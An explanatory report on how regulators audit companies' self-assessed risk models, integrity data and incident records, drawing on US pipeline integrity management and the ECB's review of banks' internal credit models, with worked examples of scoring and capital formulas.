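# Can regulators audit companies' own risk models and incident records? Evidence from hazardous industries and banking, and its use for AI developers

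## What do regulators audit when companies assess their own risks?

Companies that run gas pipelines, chemical plants, banks and nuclear reactors usually know more about their own hazards than the officials who supervise them. Regulators in many of these industries therefore leave part of the safety analysis to the companies. Bamberger (2006) described a trend in which regulators "enlist the judgment of the private firms they regulate". The company must work out what could go wrong, decide what to do about it, put both in writing and keep records of what happens afterwards. An inspector then checks the result, which is difficult because almost all the evidence comes from the company itself.

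### Why regulators leave the analysis to the operator

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. It sorts rules by the stage at which government intervenes in a firm's work. Technology-based rules govern what the firm does, such as which valve it fits or which process it uses. Performance-based rules govern results, such as the level of emissions. Management-based rules govern planning. The government requires a plan in which the firm identifies hazards, chooses controls, monitors them and corrects failures, but leaves the content to the firm. Most such rules also oblige the firm to carry out its plan, but some require only the plan. Massachusetts, for instance, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan for reductions but not to carry out those plans. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some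 of the projects they had identified.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a performance limit is usually enough where government can measure the harm cheaply. Where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, government can find a good technique and require all of them to use it. Management-based regulation is for cases where neither condition holds. No laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and serious accidents are too rare for a regulator to learn much by counting them. The US workplace safety agency's rule on chemical processes covers more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical firms to public wastewater plants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that even among fruit juice makers, no two used the same ingredients, technique or premises.

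Fixed rules also go out of date. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes how the risks changed as offshore oil producers moved into deeper water with more complex facilities, sometimes in ways that regulators found hard to identify or measure. The committee also found that regulators seldom rely on one type of rule. US pipeline regulators prescribe an electric current that protects steel against corrosion, because it works almost everywhere. They set a formula for pressure, and designers choose the steel and wall thickness to fit. Damage by excavators depends on who digs where, so each operator must write its own prevention programme, in addition to a compulsory call-before-you-dig service.

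The evidence that management-based regulation makes people safer is suggestive at best. After US meat and poultry plants came under hazard-planning rules in the late 1990s, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven tracked bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report these figures but note that the before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the results unlikely to be reliable enough to make the approach the mainstay of environmental protection. The National Academies' closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, reports a general lack of systematic research on which type of rule works under which conditions.

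### The information problem

The operator is best placed to do the analysis because of what it knows, but that knowledge also lets it hide what it finds. Regulators need what the law review article *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) calls "accurate information that private firms do not want to disclose". Coglianese and Lazer argue that the hazards only a firm's expertise would uncover are often ones the firm has both the ability and a reason to hide.

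They illustrate the incentive with a simple calculation. Suppose a hazard study has a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to the firm. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The average value falls to minus $100,000, even before the cost of the study, and a firm that is free to choose will not do it. The regulator can make the study compulsory, but it then has to tell a thorough study from a token one, and the deterrent effect of a penalty depends on the chance of detection as much as on the size of the fine.

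Closer monitoring can discourage a company from studying its own risks. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) analyses a bank that can build one risk model to show its supervisor and a better one to guide its own investments. If the supervisor always finds the better model and uses it to forbid investments the bank wants, the bank may not build it. In the paper's worked example, a heavily indebted bank under full monitoring uses only a crude model, and as a result funds a project that loses money for both its shareholders and its creditors. Without monitoring, it would have built the better model and avoided the project. With less debt, the same bank builds the better model anyway, and full monitoring is best. The analysis is theoretical, covers one bank and one investment decision, and gives no figure for how much monitoring is too much in practice, but it is a reason for inspectors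 to ask what an operator chose not to study.

### What the operator shows the inspector

Regulators audit three kinds of material: internal risk models, integrity data and incident records. An internal risk model is the operator's own method for estimating how likely and how serious its failures are. A bank's model, for example, estimates the chance that a borrower defaults and how much the bank would then lose. Integrity data are records of the physical or technical condition of a system. For a pipeline, they include the type of steel, the wall thickness, the date and result of the last pressure test, and any repairs since. An incident record is the operator's log of accidents, failures and near misses, whether or not the law requires it to report them. For example, the food rules require a fish processor to identify its critical control points, the steps at which it can remove a hazard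 or keep it within bounds, and to set a limit for each. The processor's log of every breach of a limit, and the correction that followed, is an incident record.

The risk model uses the integrity data as inputs, and operators often set its failure rates from the incident record. A false entry in either source can therefore affect the risk estimate without being detectable from the estimate alone.

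A safety case combines risk models and incident records in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of an oil platform might argue that a gas leak will not kill the crew because detectors will close the valves in time, and support this with test results for the detectors, the platform's leak history and a model of how gas spreads. Britain's offshore regulator adopted a safety case regime to catch dangers that arise when many factors interact on one installation, which narrower rules tend to miss. Researchers have since proposed safety cases for advanced AI models.

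### Four questions for an inspector

An inspector with this material on the desk can ask four things about it, each harder to answer than the one before.

1. Does the document exist? A checklist and access to the files are enough.
2. Does the operator follow it? The inspector has to watch the work, or else trust the operator's log of what happened on the other days.
3. Are its data true? This takes evidence that the operator did not prepare: a measurement by the inspector, a laboratory sample, a supplier's invoice, a worker who is willing to talk.
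4. Is its conclusion right? Here the inspector needs the skill to carry out validation, which means testing whether a model's estimates are right as opposed to whether its paperwork is complete.

Coglianese and Lazer describe similar requirements for cases where a firm would rather not carry out a costly plan. They write that the regulator needs enough access to the firm's planning to evaluate the data independently, the technical capacity to judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm does what it planned.

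In the early years of the American food rules, regulators fell far short of that. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read documents. The US Department of Agriculture, by contrast, had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant all the time. They could see whether a plant followed its plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

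In 2000 and 2001, the department sent people to review 47 plants in depth, and they found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were slightly less than 1% of all the plants, and their violation rate can stand for the industry's only if the department picked them without regard to suspected trouble. Even so, these plants had a government inspector permanently on site, and the gaps were in the analysis that the rest of each plan depended on.

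### How a pipeline can pass and still be unsafe

A hypothetical gas pipe under a suburb is 600 millimetres across, with a wall 10 millimetres thick. Engineers estimate the pressure at which such a pipe starts to deform by doubling the strength of the steel, multiplying by the wall thickness and dividing by the diameter. For steel with a strength of 240 megapascals, that gives 2 × 240 × 10 / 600 = 8 megapascals, or 80 bar. The operator halves this figure because people live nearby, then multiplies it by a seam factor, which is 1 because the operator's database lists the pipe as seamless. The resulting limit is 40 bar, and the operator runs the pipe at 36 bar.

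An inspector finds that an operator's safety plan is complete, signed and up to date. She compares it with the patrol sheets and pressure readings and finds that the crews have done everything in it. The operator passes the checks on whether it has a plan and whether it follows the plan.

However, the builders used a length of old welded pipe, which has a seam, so the factor in this example should be 0.8. Decades ago, a clerk copied the wrong line from a purchase order. The true limit is 32 bar, and the operator has been exceeding it by 4 bar all along. The inspector could not discover this by reading the plan and the patrol sheets. Somebody has to dig down to the pipe and look at it, or find the original purchase order.

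Suppose the operator then corrects the entry and lowers the pressure to 30 bar. Its assessment of the segment can still be wrong. The risk model assigns points for corrosion, excavation damage and seam defects, adds them up, and ranks this segment among the safest in the network. Adding the points ignores how one threat can worsen another, as when corrosion thins the metal next to a weak seam. The operator also based the points for seam defects on its own past failures, which are few because it owns little pipe of this kind. It will therefore repair other segments first, even though its data on this one are now correct. Whether inspectors can catch such a fault is the hard question in pipeline integrity management, the American regime under which operators rank their own segments by risk.

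### Who does the checking

Inspection means a check by the regulator's own staff, and how often they need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a plant may clean its surfaces only while an inspector is present, so checking cleanliness requires an almost continuous presence, whereas an occasional visit is enough to check whether the plant has installed refrigeration. Regulators also differ on when they read the operator's plan. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States reads them afterwards. In March, the European Central Bank (2026) announced that, subject to safeguards, it is moving from prior to later assessment of changes to banks' credit-risk models.

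In a third-party audit, a body other than the operator or the regulator checks the firm's compliance. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each firm's plan for reducing toxic chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using private auditors, including insurers' engineers, for its chemical accident rules. Third-party audits allow more checking on a small public budget, but the regulator must then judge whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

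An internal audit is a check by the operator's own people. The American chemical safety rule, for example, requires firms to arrange a compliance audit every three years.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries and described what each kind of auditor tends to do well. Internal auditors have the best access and know the product, but they serve private interests. An outside auditor that the company selects has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the company to hire it again. An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be chosen again, but this gives it a reason to do good work. These types are idealised, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, and many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest too.

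Their division of an audit into three stages is more useful for the four questions. The stages are developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can carry out each one. In the cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, public bodies judge the evidence, but the plants' internal staff help to collect it. An independent judge who works only from evidence the operator gathered has little chance of finding a false measurement, though she can still find a bad argument.

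### Honest error and strategic misreporting

The clerk who copied the wrong line made an honest mistake, but an engineer who suspects a welded seam may deliberately leave the entry unchanged, knowing that confirming the seam would force a cut in pressure. The database looks the same in both cases.

Clerical mistakes and deliberate misreporting call for different checks. Clerical mistakes should fall in both directions, some making the pipe look stronger than it is and some weaker, and a random sample of excavations will give a fair idea of how many there are. Help from the regulator is often enough to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer say the regulator can act as a kind of consultant, sharing what it has learned from other firms. Deliberate misreporting tends to err in one direction and to occur where a true entry would cost the operator money. An operator that knows which records the inspector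 will sample can also put those in order. To counter deliberate misreporting, Coglianese and Lazer list punishment for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the data.

Omissions are especially hard for inspectors to catch. A firm may write nothing false in its plan and still leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to spot, particularly if they are expensive to fix. Checking the hazards that are listed will not reveal the missing ones, so inspectors need a separate idea of what the plan should contain, perhaps from industry experts who know the process and have no stake in the plant.

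Penalties can discourage honest reporting. If a firm's records may serve as evidence against it, its staff will write down less, so American authorities have tried to assure companies that they will generally not use internal environmental audits against them. This helps with firms that want to find their own mistakes, but does little about firms that already know of them and keep quiet. The 42 meat and poultry plants with incomplete hazard analyses may have included both kinds, since a plan looks the same whether the manager had never heard of a pathogen or left it out to save the cost of controlling it.

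## Can an inspector tell whether an operator's risk model is sound?

Operators of American gas transmission pipelines must rank their pipes in populated areas by risk, and since 2004 inspectors have had to judge the models behind the rankings. Transmission pipelines are the large, high-pressure pipes that carry gas across country to towns and power stations, and about 298,000 miles of them run onshore. *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, covers the first ten years in detail. Inspectors had found many gaps in what the models covered and in how operators justified them, but many inspectors felt unequipped to judge the calculations.

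### The steps of integrity management

The regulator is the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation. It oversees pipelines that cross state borders, and state agencies oversee most of the others. In 2014 PHMSA had 99 inspectors and the states had 376.

Before 2004, inspectors checked that gas pipeline operators met minimum standards, which did not include testing the condition of pipe already in the ground. Some pipelines had run for 40 years or more without such a test, according to *Natural Gas Pipeline Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The 2004 rule added integrity management, a cycle in which the operator identifies populated areas and threats, scores the risk, tests the pipe and repairs it.

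To find the populated areas, the operator estimates how far the heat would reach if the pipe ruptured and the gas caught fire. The formula is r = 0.69 × d × √p, where r is the radius in feet, d the pipe's diameter in inches and p its maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. For a 24-inch pipe at 911 pounds per square inch, the radius is 500 feet. The operator draws a circle of this radius around each point along the line and counts the homes and places such as schools and churches inside it. Where the count is high enough, the pipe lies in a "high consequence area". The operator may instead start from an older classification by population density. About 7% of transmission mileage lies in high consequence areas.

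The operator then decides which threats apply to each segment of pipe there. An industry standard lists nine:

- external corrosion
- internal corrosion
- stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and a corrosive environment together crack the metal
- manufacturing defects
- construction defects
- equipment failure
- damage by third parties, such as excavators
- operating errors
- weather and earth movement

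An operator may dismiss a threat for a segment if it can justify doing so. It then scores the risk from the remaining threats and ranks the segments.

The operator tests pipes in the order of the ranking and chooses the test method according to the threats. In an in-line inspection, the operator sends a device with sensors through the pipe. In a pressure test, the operator usually fills the pipe with water at a much higher pressure than the gas will ever reach. In direct assessment, the operator surveys the line for signs of corrosion, then digs down to the pipe at selected spots. Operators had to test half of their pipe in populated areas by December 2007, starting with the riskiest segments, and the rest by December 2012. They must retest for corrosion at least every seven years. They repair or replace any defective pipe the tests find, and use other measures, such as staff training or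 automatic valves, against threats that no test can detect.

An error in the scoring can therefore lead to the wrong test. In May 2009 an 18-inch gas pipe ruptured near Palm City, Florida, causing three minor injuries; the gas did not ignite. The pipe had a polyethylene tape coating, the type with the highest risk weighting for stress corrosion cracking. But the operator gave neighbouring segments very low scores for that threat because its pipes in the region had no history of such failures. Partly because of this analysis, it inspected the line in 2004 with a tool that measures metal loss but cannot accurately detect lengthwise cracks. Cracks along the lengthwise seam caused the rupture. The operator had also left this section out of its integrity programme because it had not counted a nearby high school when deciding which sections to cover.

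### How a relative risk model ranks pipes

The rule allows four kinds of risk assessment. Experts can judge the risk from their knowledge of the system. A relative model turns their knowledge and the pipe's characteristics into scores. A scenario-based model traces the chains of events that could lead to a failure. A probabilistic model calculates an absolute figure, such as deaths per mile per year. Six of the seven operators the NTSB interviewed used relative models. The seventh described its method as expert judgement, but it also produced a relative ranking.

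A relative model starts from physical facts. For external corrosion, these might be the pipe material, the coating, the corrosion protection and the soil. The operator gives each a number. One set of slides from a PHMSA working group, for instance, has 8 points for a shallow covering of earth, 6 for a wrinkled bend, 4 for moderate soil and 3 for a coating in fair condition. The model multiplies each number by a weight, which represents its importance, and adds the results to give a likelihood score for the threat. It does the same for the other threats, then combines the scores:

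risk = consequence × (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₉L₉)

Here L₁ to L₉ are the likelihood scores for the nine threats, w₁ to w₉ are their weights, and the consequence is mostly a measure of how many people live nearby. The whole model may contain hundreds of factors, each with its own scale and weight.

An invented example with three threats shows how much the weights affect the result. Segments A and B have the same consequences, so only their likelihood scores matter.

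| Threat | Segment A | Segment B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External corrosion | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Excavation damage | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Earth movement | 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total, first weights** | **4.8** | **3.8** | | |
| **Total, second weights** | **3.4** | **4.6** | | |

The operator tests pipe A before pipe B under the first set of weights and B before A under the second, although neither pipe has changed. If the weight on excavation damage stays at 0.3, the order reverses when the weight on corrosion falls below about 0.41. An inspector can check all the arithmetic and still not know which pipe should come first, because that depends on whether the correct weight on corrosion is closer to 0.5 or 0.3.

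Operators that buy their software usually begin with the vendor's default weights, which their engineers adjust to fit past failures and their own intuition. The NTSB found little research on how to choose these weights. The operators it interviewed gave heavy weights to external corrosion and third-party damage, and most used the same weights across their whole transmission network. A pipe that crosses an earthquake fault could then rank too low, because earth movement has the same low weight there as everywhere else.

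Averaging can also hide a dangerous segment. One operator ranked populated areas by the average risk of their segments, weighted by length. The median area was 2,165 feet long, and the median segment was 20 feet. If one 20-foot segment in a 2,165-foot area scores 9 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.06, so the dangerous segment has almost no effect on when the operator tests the area.

None of the models the NTSB examined showed the uncertainty in its results. PHMSA tells operators to assume a cautious value where data are missing, but a final score of 4.8 looks the same whether it comes from measurements or assumptions. Nobody can tell from these scores whether a difference between two pipeline segments reflects a real difference in risk.

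A probabilistic model is easier to challenge, at least in principle, because an inspector can compare an estimate such as one rupture per 1,000 miles per year with the record. A relative score of 4.8 can't be checked this way because it doesn't correspond to any particular number of failures. Several of the seven operators were moving towards probabilistic models or considering them. They said they lacked data on accidents too small to report, on accidents with several causes, and on how often each kind of defect leads to failure. The NTSB found no extensive research on whether probabilistic models make pipelines safer than simpler models do.

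### Why addition misses threats that make each other worse

An operator can adjust the weights, but adding up the threats is a more basic problem. The sum leaves out the extra danger when one threat worsens another, as when corrosion occurs beside a weak seam.

Suppose that, per 1,000 miles per year, pipes with only corrosion fail twice, pipes with only dents fail three times, and pipes with both fail 15 times. A model that adds the two risks gives pipes with both defects a score of 5. It therefore ranks them below pipes that face only landslides and fail six times, although pipes with both defects fail two and a half times as often. Tripling the weights for corrosion and dents would raise the score to the correct 15, but the model would then overstate the risk threefold for pipes with only one of the defects.

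The remedy is an extra term that applies only when both threats are present, which in this example would add 10. But nine threats can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and an operator needs a way to decide which ones matter. Regulations require operators to consider such interactions, but the industry standard gives little more than one example, corrosion at a place with third-party damage. Most of the seven operators listed the interactions they considered, but their lists differed, and none covered more than two threats at once. Several operators wrote in their plans that adding the individual risks already accounted for interactions. The NTSB defines threats as interacting when their joint risk is greater than the sum of their individual risks, so addition cannot account for them.

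### What inspectors could and could not check

The NTSB analysed accident and enforcement data and read two internal PHMSA reviews of inspection results. Its staff interviewed inspectors from all five PHMSA regions and from five states, as well as the seven operators, out of roughly 890 in the industry. The association of state pipeline inspectors also surveyed its members and received 23 replies. The interviews and survey are better evidence of which difficulties inspectors meet than of how common each one is.

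State inspectors used a 132-page protocol that instructed them to verify that a model combined its factors "in an appropriate manner" and gave a complete, accurate and objective analysis of risk. To verify this for the pipes in the table, an inspector would need to judge the weights. Several inspectors told the NTSB that they felt they lacked the expertise or authority to challenge operators' models.

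In the survey, 22 inspectors rated how hard it was to verify compliance in five areas. Threat identification received the most ratings of "most difficult" (five), followed by risk assessment (four). Risk assessment received the most ratings in the top two grades of difficulty combined (15), followed by threat identification (13) and pipe testing (11). Differences of one or two ratings mean little in such a small survey, but the replies fit what inspectors said in interviews.

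The NTSB concluded that inspectors lacked the training to verify whether a risk assessment was valid. To lead an integrity management inspection, a state inspector had to complete at least 14 PHMSA courses. Six dealt specifically with gas integrity management, including the inspection protocol, in-line inspection and internal corrosion, but none of the six was listed as a course on risk modelling.

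Operators did not always have that expertise either. Only two of the seven required the person who validated the model to know mathematics or statistics, and one asked for a high school education and eight years in the industry. Engineers usually validated a model by reviewing its rankings once a year, comparing them with past leaks and their own judgment of where the danger lay, and adjusting the weights if necessary. This can catch an absurd result, but it is unlikely to reveal a risk the engineers have overlooked if they keep adjusting the model until it matches their expectations.

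Inspectors nevertheless recorded many deficiencies. In the first round of federal inspections, which ran to December 2010, the most common finding was that the operator had not adequately evaluated interactions between threats, recorded in 56% of inspections. In 30%, inspectors found that the operator had dismissed threats without adequate justification. State inspectors also often reported both problems. Of 188 possible issues, inadequate evaluation of interactions was the fourth most common, and dismissing threats without adequate justification tied for seventh.

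These figures could mean that inspectors can judge risk models. Inspectors did much more than check that a plan existed, and a model that fails to account for interactions can give wrong results. Inspectors also seem to have become more demanding. When the GAO looked at the earliest inspections in 2006, with 20 federal and 117 state inspections begun or complete, officials mainly reported that operators needed to document their procedures better, and reported few problems that called for enforcement.

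The figures are also consistent with inspectors having a narrower skill, which is spotting what a plan leaves out. An inspector can see that a plan has no list of interactions, or gives no reason for dismissing a threat, without knowing whether the model's numbers are right. Some operators automatically dismissed a threat when its score fell below a threshold, and only one of those the NTSB interviewed explained its thresholds in its plan. An inspector can record the missing explanation as a finding. But if the operator then supplies one, deciding whether the threshold is safe takes knowledge that many inspectors felt they lacked.

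The narrower reading fits the evidence better, although some inspectors did criticize the method itself. One state inspector reported in the survey that an operator's scoring changed from region to region, so its ranking was not valid for the system as a whole. Another objected that experts were reordering the model's results. Inspectors without advanced statistics can find missing threats and inconsistencies like these, but a consistent model with the wrong weights is much harder for them to catch. The inspection figures count only the faults that inspectors noticed, so they cannot show how many such models passed.

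### What the accident figures add

The NTSB found no evidence that incidents in populated areas had become rarer, as they should have if the models had directed tests and repairs to the right pipes. Operators reported 6 incidents in these areas in 2010, 10 in 2011, 14 in 2012 and 12 in 2013. The areas had 7% of the pipeline mileage but 11% of the incidents.

Corrosion and faulty pipe or welds caused 5 of the 42 incidents in populated areas, compared with 95 of 333 elsewhere. Pipe tests mainly detect these defects, so the NTSB inferred that the testing programme was keeping such failures low. This is weak evidence about the models, because operators had to test all their pipe in populated areas by the end of 2012, regardless of how they ranked its risk. Equipment failure was the most common cause in these areas, with 12 incidents, followed by excavation damage with 8.

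The comparison has other weaknesses. PHMSA began publishing the mileage of pipe in populated areas only in 2010, so nobody could calculate an accident rate for the years before the rule. It changed the reporting criteria in 2011. Accidents in populated areas are more likely to cause enough damage to be reportable. The figures therefore cannot establish that the models failed, but they are no evidence that the models worked.

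### Relying less on the model

The NTSB proposed that PHMSA set minimum criteria for dismissing threats, list the interactions between threats that every operator must evaluate, and train inspectors to judge the technical validity of risk assessments. It also proposed that PHMSA find out whether the four permitted kinds of assessment make pipelines equally safe, which nobody knew. The study suggested that a central group of specialists might judge whether a model was properly calibrated more consistently than inspectors spread across the country.

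Another approach is to make safety depend less on the model. Operators using direct assessment look only for corrosion, and only where they expect it. In-line inspection and pressure tests cover the whole segment and can detect defects from several threats, so they may find a problem that the model did not predict. Between 2010 and 2013, in-line inspection led to 663 repairs per 1,000 miles, compared with 264 for direct assessment, although the rates are not directly comparable because operators use the methods on different pipes. Four serious accidents in populated areas occurred on pipe that operators had checked by direct assessment. Three of them had causes other than corrosion, including the 2010 explosion in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people.

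The NTSB wanted PHMSA to stop operators from using direct assessment as their only test, and to require every transmission pipeline to accommodate in-line inspection devices. In the survey, one state inspector went further and suggested testing all transmission pipelines while dropping many of the other requirements. This would be difficult on lines with low pressure or low flow. Some lines are a town's only source of gas, so shutting them down would cut off customers.

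Even with more testing, operators would still need risk models. Pipe tests cannot find an operating error before it happens, and they do not readily detect failing equipment. Operating errors and equipment failures together caused 17 of the 42 incidents in populated areas. For such threats, operators still have to estimate where the risk is greatest, and inspectors have to judge that estimate.

### What PHMSA did next

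The Department of Transportation had commissioned its own review after San Bruno, carried out by a senior PHMSA employee. PHMSA's *Pipeline Integrity Management*, a summary last updated in April 2016, reports that the review noted the "general inadequacy of industry risk-models". The summary also acknowledges that compliance is harder to determine objectively under this kind of regulation than under fixed rules, and that some operators might adopt the principles without understanding the substance.

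PHMSA held a public workshop on risk modelling in September 2015. According to PHMSA's later account, a working group then met five times in 2016 and 2017, with advice from industry, regulators, national laboratories and the public. The group's slides criticise the inspection system, describing weightings as "problematic" but apparently compulsory under the inspection protocols, which followed the wording of the industry standard. If that is right, an operator that replaced its weights with something better risked an adverse inspection finding.

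In August 2018, PHMSA's notice *Pipeline Safety* (2018) invited comments on a draft report about risk models. According to the law firm Bracewell's summary, *Draft Pipeline Risk Modeling Report Issued for Public Comment*, the draft called for models to account for interacting threats and for operators to consider unlikely events with severe consequences. In the draft, PHMSA acknowledged that only a minority of operators had moved to quantitative, probabilistic models. The final version, PHMSA's *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020), surveys methods and tools for gas and hazardous liquid pipelines.

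The regulations changed more slowly. PHMSA proposed a major revision of gas integrity management in March 2016. Its stated aims included better risk analysis, better records and the testing of more pipe. It finalised a gas transmission rule in October 2019, after more than eight years of work, and the rule took effect in July 2020. *Agile approaches for transitioning to quantitative risk assessment modeling*, a 2022 article in the trade magazine Gas Processing News, described the industry as moving towards quantitative models. PHMSA was still exploring guidelines on how much risk is acceptable. Without such guidelines, an inspector may have no agreed limit against which to judge even a sound probabilistic estimate.

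Progress on the NTSB's recommendations was also gradual. The study made 22 to PHMSA, and one was closed by August 2015 (Mayberry, 2015, *Update on Mandates and Recommendations*). In December 2018, PHMSA still listed three of the most relevant with the NTSB status "open, acceptable action": guidance on interacting threats, training for inspectors in risk assessment, and a comparison of the four kinds of model. By December 2020, of the three, only the training recommendation remained on PHMSA's list of open items, presumably because the NTSB had closed the other two.

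Later reports to Congress do not show whether inspectors have since received the risk assessment training that the NTSB recommended in 2015. The law requires PHMSA to report each year on the recommendations it received in the previous year, so PHMSA's *Report to Congress NTSB Pipeline Safety Recommendations CY 2024* (2025) covers only the two that the NTSB issued in 2024.

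## What do specialist reviewers find when they open the models?

Many American pipeline inspectors felt unequipped to judge operators' calculations, so their record does not show what trained specialists would have found. Banking offers a better test. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, sent teams of modelling experts into 65 banks to examine models that supervisors had already approved and that help set the banks' capital requirements. The final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), describes 200 investigations and more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them of high severity.

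### How a model sets a bank's capital requirement

A bank's capital is mostly money its shareholders have invested and profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The basic international minimum is 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and supervisors usually require more. To calculate risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that reflects its risk. A €100 million portfolio with a risk weight of 34% counts as €34 million, so the bank needs at least €2.7 million of capital for it.

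Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the risk weights. With the supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own model instead. The probability of default (PD) is the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover. A formula in the law turns these estimates into a capital requirement. It first works out how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For mortgages, the rest is simple:

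capital = loans × LGD × (default rate in the bad year − PD)

The formula subtracts the PD because banks cover the losses of an average year separately. Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 times the result, so the capital equals 8% of risk-weighted assets. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical €100 million of mortgages.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 1.6% | 0.8% |
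| Default rate in the bad year | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| LGD | 20% | 20% |
| Capital required | €2.7 million | €1.7 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | €34 million | €22 million |

Halving the probability of default (PD) cuts the capital requirement by more than a third, and halving the loss given default (LGD) would halve it. The bank can use the freed capital to support more lending or return it to shareholders. According to the ECB (2025), the banks it supervises directly used internal models for roughly €3.7 trillion of risk-weighted credit exposure in June 2024, about 60% of their total.

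### How an investigation ran

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, supervisors worried that banks with similar loans were reporting different risk weights, and that the models had become too complex to check. The ECB launched its review in 2016 and spent more than a year preparing. It wrote a guide to its interpretation of the law, a standard data request for the banks, and a set of tests for every team to apply.

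The teams examined nearly all the approved models for trading losses and for losses on derivatives contracts. There were too many credit models to examine them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or appeared to perform poorly. This selection probably raised the rate of findings, but the chosen models still covered 66% of the eligible credit exposure.

An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 at the bank. A credit-risk team had around nine members, including three or four outside consultants. An official from the ECB or a national authority always led the team.

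The team first requested data from the bank and checked that the reply was good enough to test. At the bank, it read the model's documentation, ran its own analyses on the bank's data, interviewed staff and had them walk through the calculations. It then drafted a report. An expert from a different national authority or the ECB checked the draft so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. The bank could also dispute the facts. Finally, specialists compared the reports from all the banks and sometimes added findings the original team had not made.

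Every credit investigation also reviewed the bank's data. For a credit model, the crucial data are the bank's records of past defaults and recoveries, which serve as its incident record. The ECB found shortcomings in data management in 92% of the 85 investigations of models for households and small businesses, and severe ones in 41%. The teams found shortcomings in 55% through their own technical tests of the data. Only about a fifth of these investigations used the more intensive form of data review, so the figures may understate the problem.

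### What the teams found

The estimates of loss given default (LGD) were the weakest part of the household and small-business models. Of the 85 investigations, 79 covered LGD. All 79 led to a finding on how the bank calculated its past losses, and 95% led to at least one high-severity finding on LGD, compared with 67% for probability of default (PD).

Past losses are hard to calculate because recoveries can take years and cost money. The bank may have to sell a house, pay lawyers and restructure the loan, then discount the money it recovers to its value on the day of default. In the ECB's example, a borrower defaults on €100 and repays €20, €10 and €5 at the end of the second, third and fourth years. The loss is 69.5% at a discount rate of 5.5% and 66.7% at a rate of 2%. Some banks lacked the records to make this calculation. In about 40% of cases, banks did not observe all the recoveries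 directly and inferred at least some, for example by comparing the debt outstanding on two dates.

Some of the PD errors were equally easy to overlook. The law requires banks to estimate PD from the long-run average of yearly default rates. In another of the ECB's examples, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven rates is 3.1%. But if the bank divides its total defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower numbers, it gets 2.7%, because the recent years, with their lower default rates, have more borrowers and so count for more. Several investigations found banks using this second method, which can easily look reasonable to someone reading the model's documentation.

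The choice of years can matter even more. In a third example, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% for 2013 to 2017, after the crisis years. These are the two PDs in the table above, so leaving out the crisis years would cut the bank's capital requirement on those mortgages by more than a third. The law requires at least five years of data, and the second calculation uses exactly five. European guidelines also require the period to represent the likely range of default rates.

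The ECB usually told a bank to change its calculation if the law prescribed one, as with the average default rate. When the law left the choice to the bank, the ECB more often asked for better analysis, justification or documentation. In those cases the specialists, like the pipeline inspectors, were often recording missing explanations. They could also test whether a model's scores separated good borrowers from bad ones. More than half the PD models for households and small businesses drew findings because they separated borrowers poorly or grouped them badly. If a model lacked an important risk factor, the ECB could order the bank to estimate it again.

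Large companies and other banks rarely default, so a bank has few cases of its own from which to model these borrowers. In 96% of investigations of these models, the teams recorded at least one high-severity finding on probability of default (PD) or loss given default (LGD). Some banks based their LGD estimates on neither actual losses nor representative data.

The ECB also reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. It wrote to all 55 about practices that fell short of its interpretation of the rules, and issued binding decisions to 21. The ECB's *Update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)* (2019), a letter to the banks, gives examples from those 21. Five of these banks had no evidence that they backtested all their models every year. At four, the staff who validated models were not strictly separate from those who developed or monitored them.

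### Why the banks had to act

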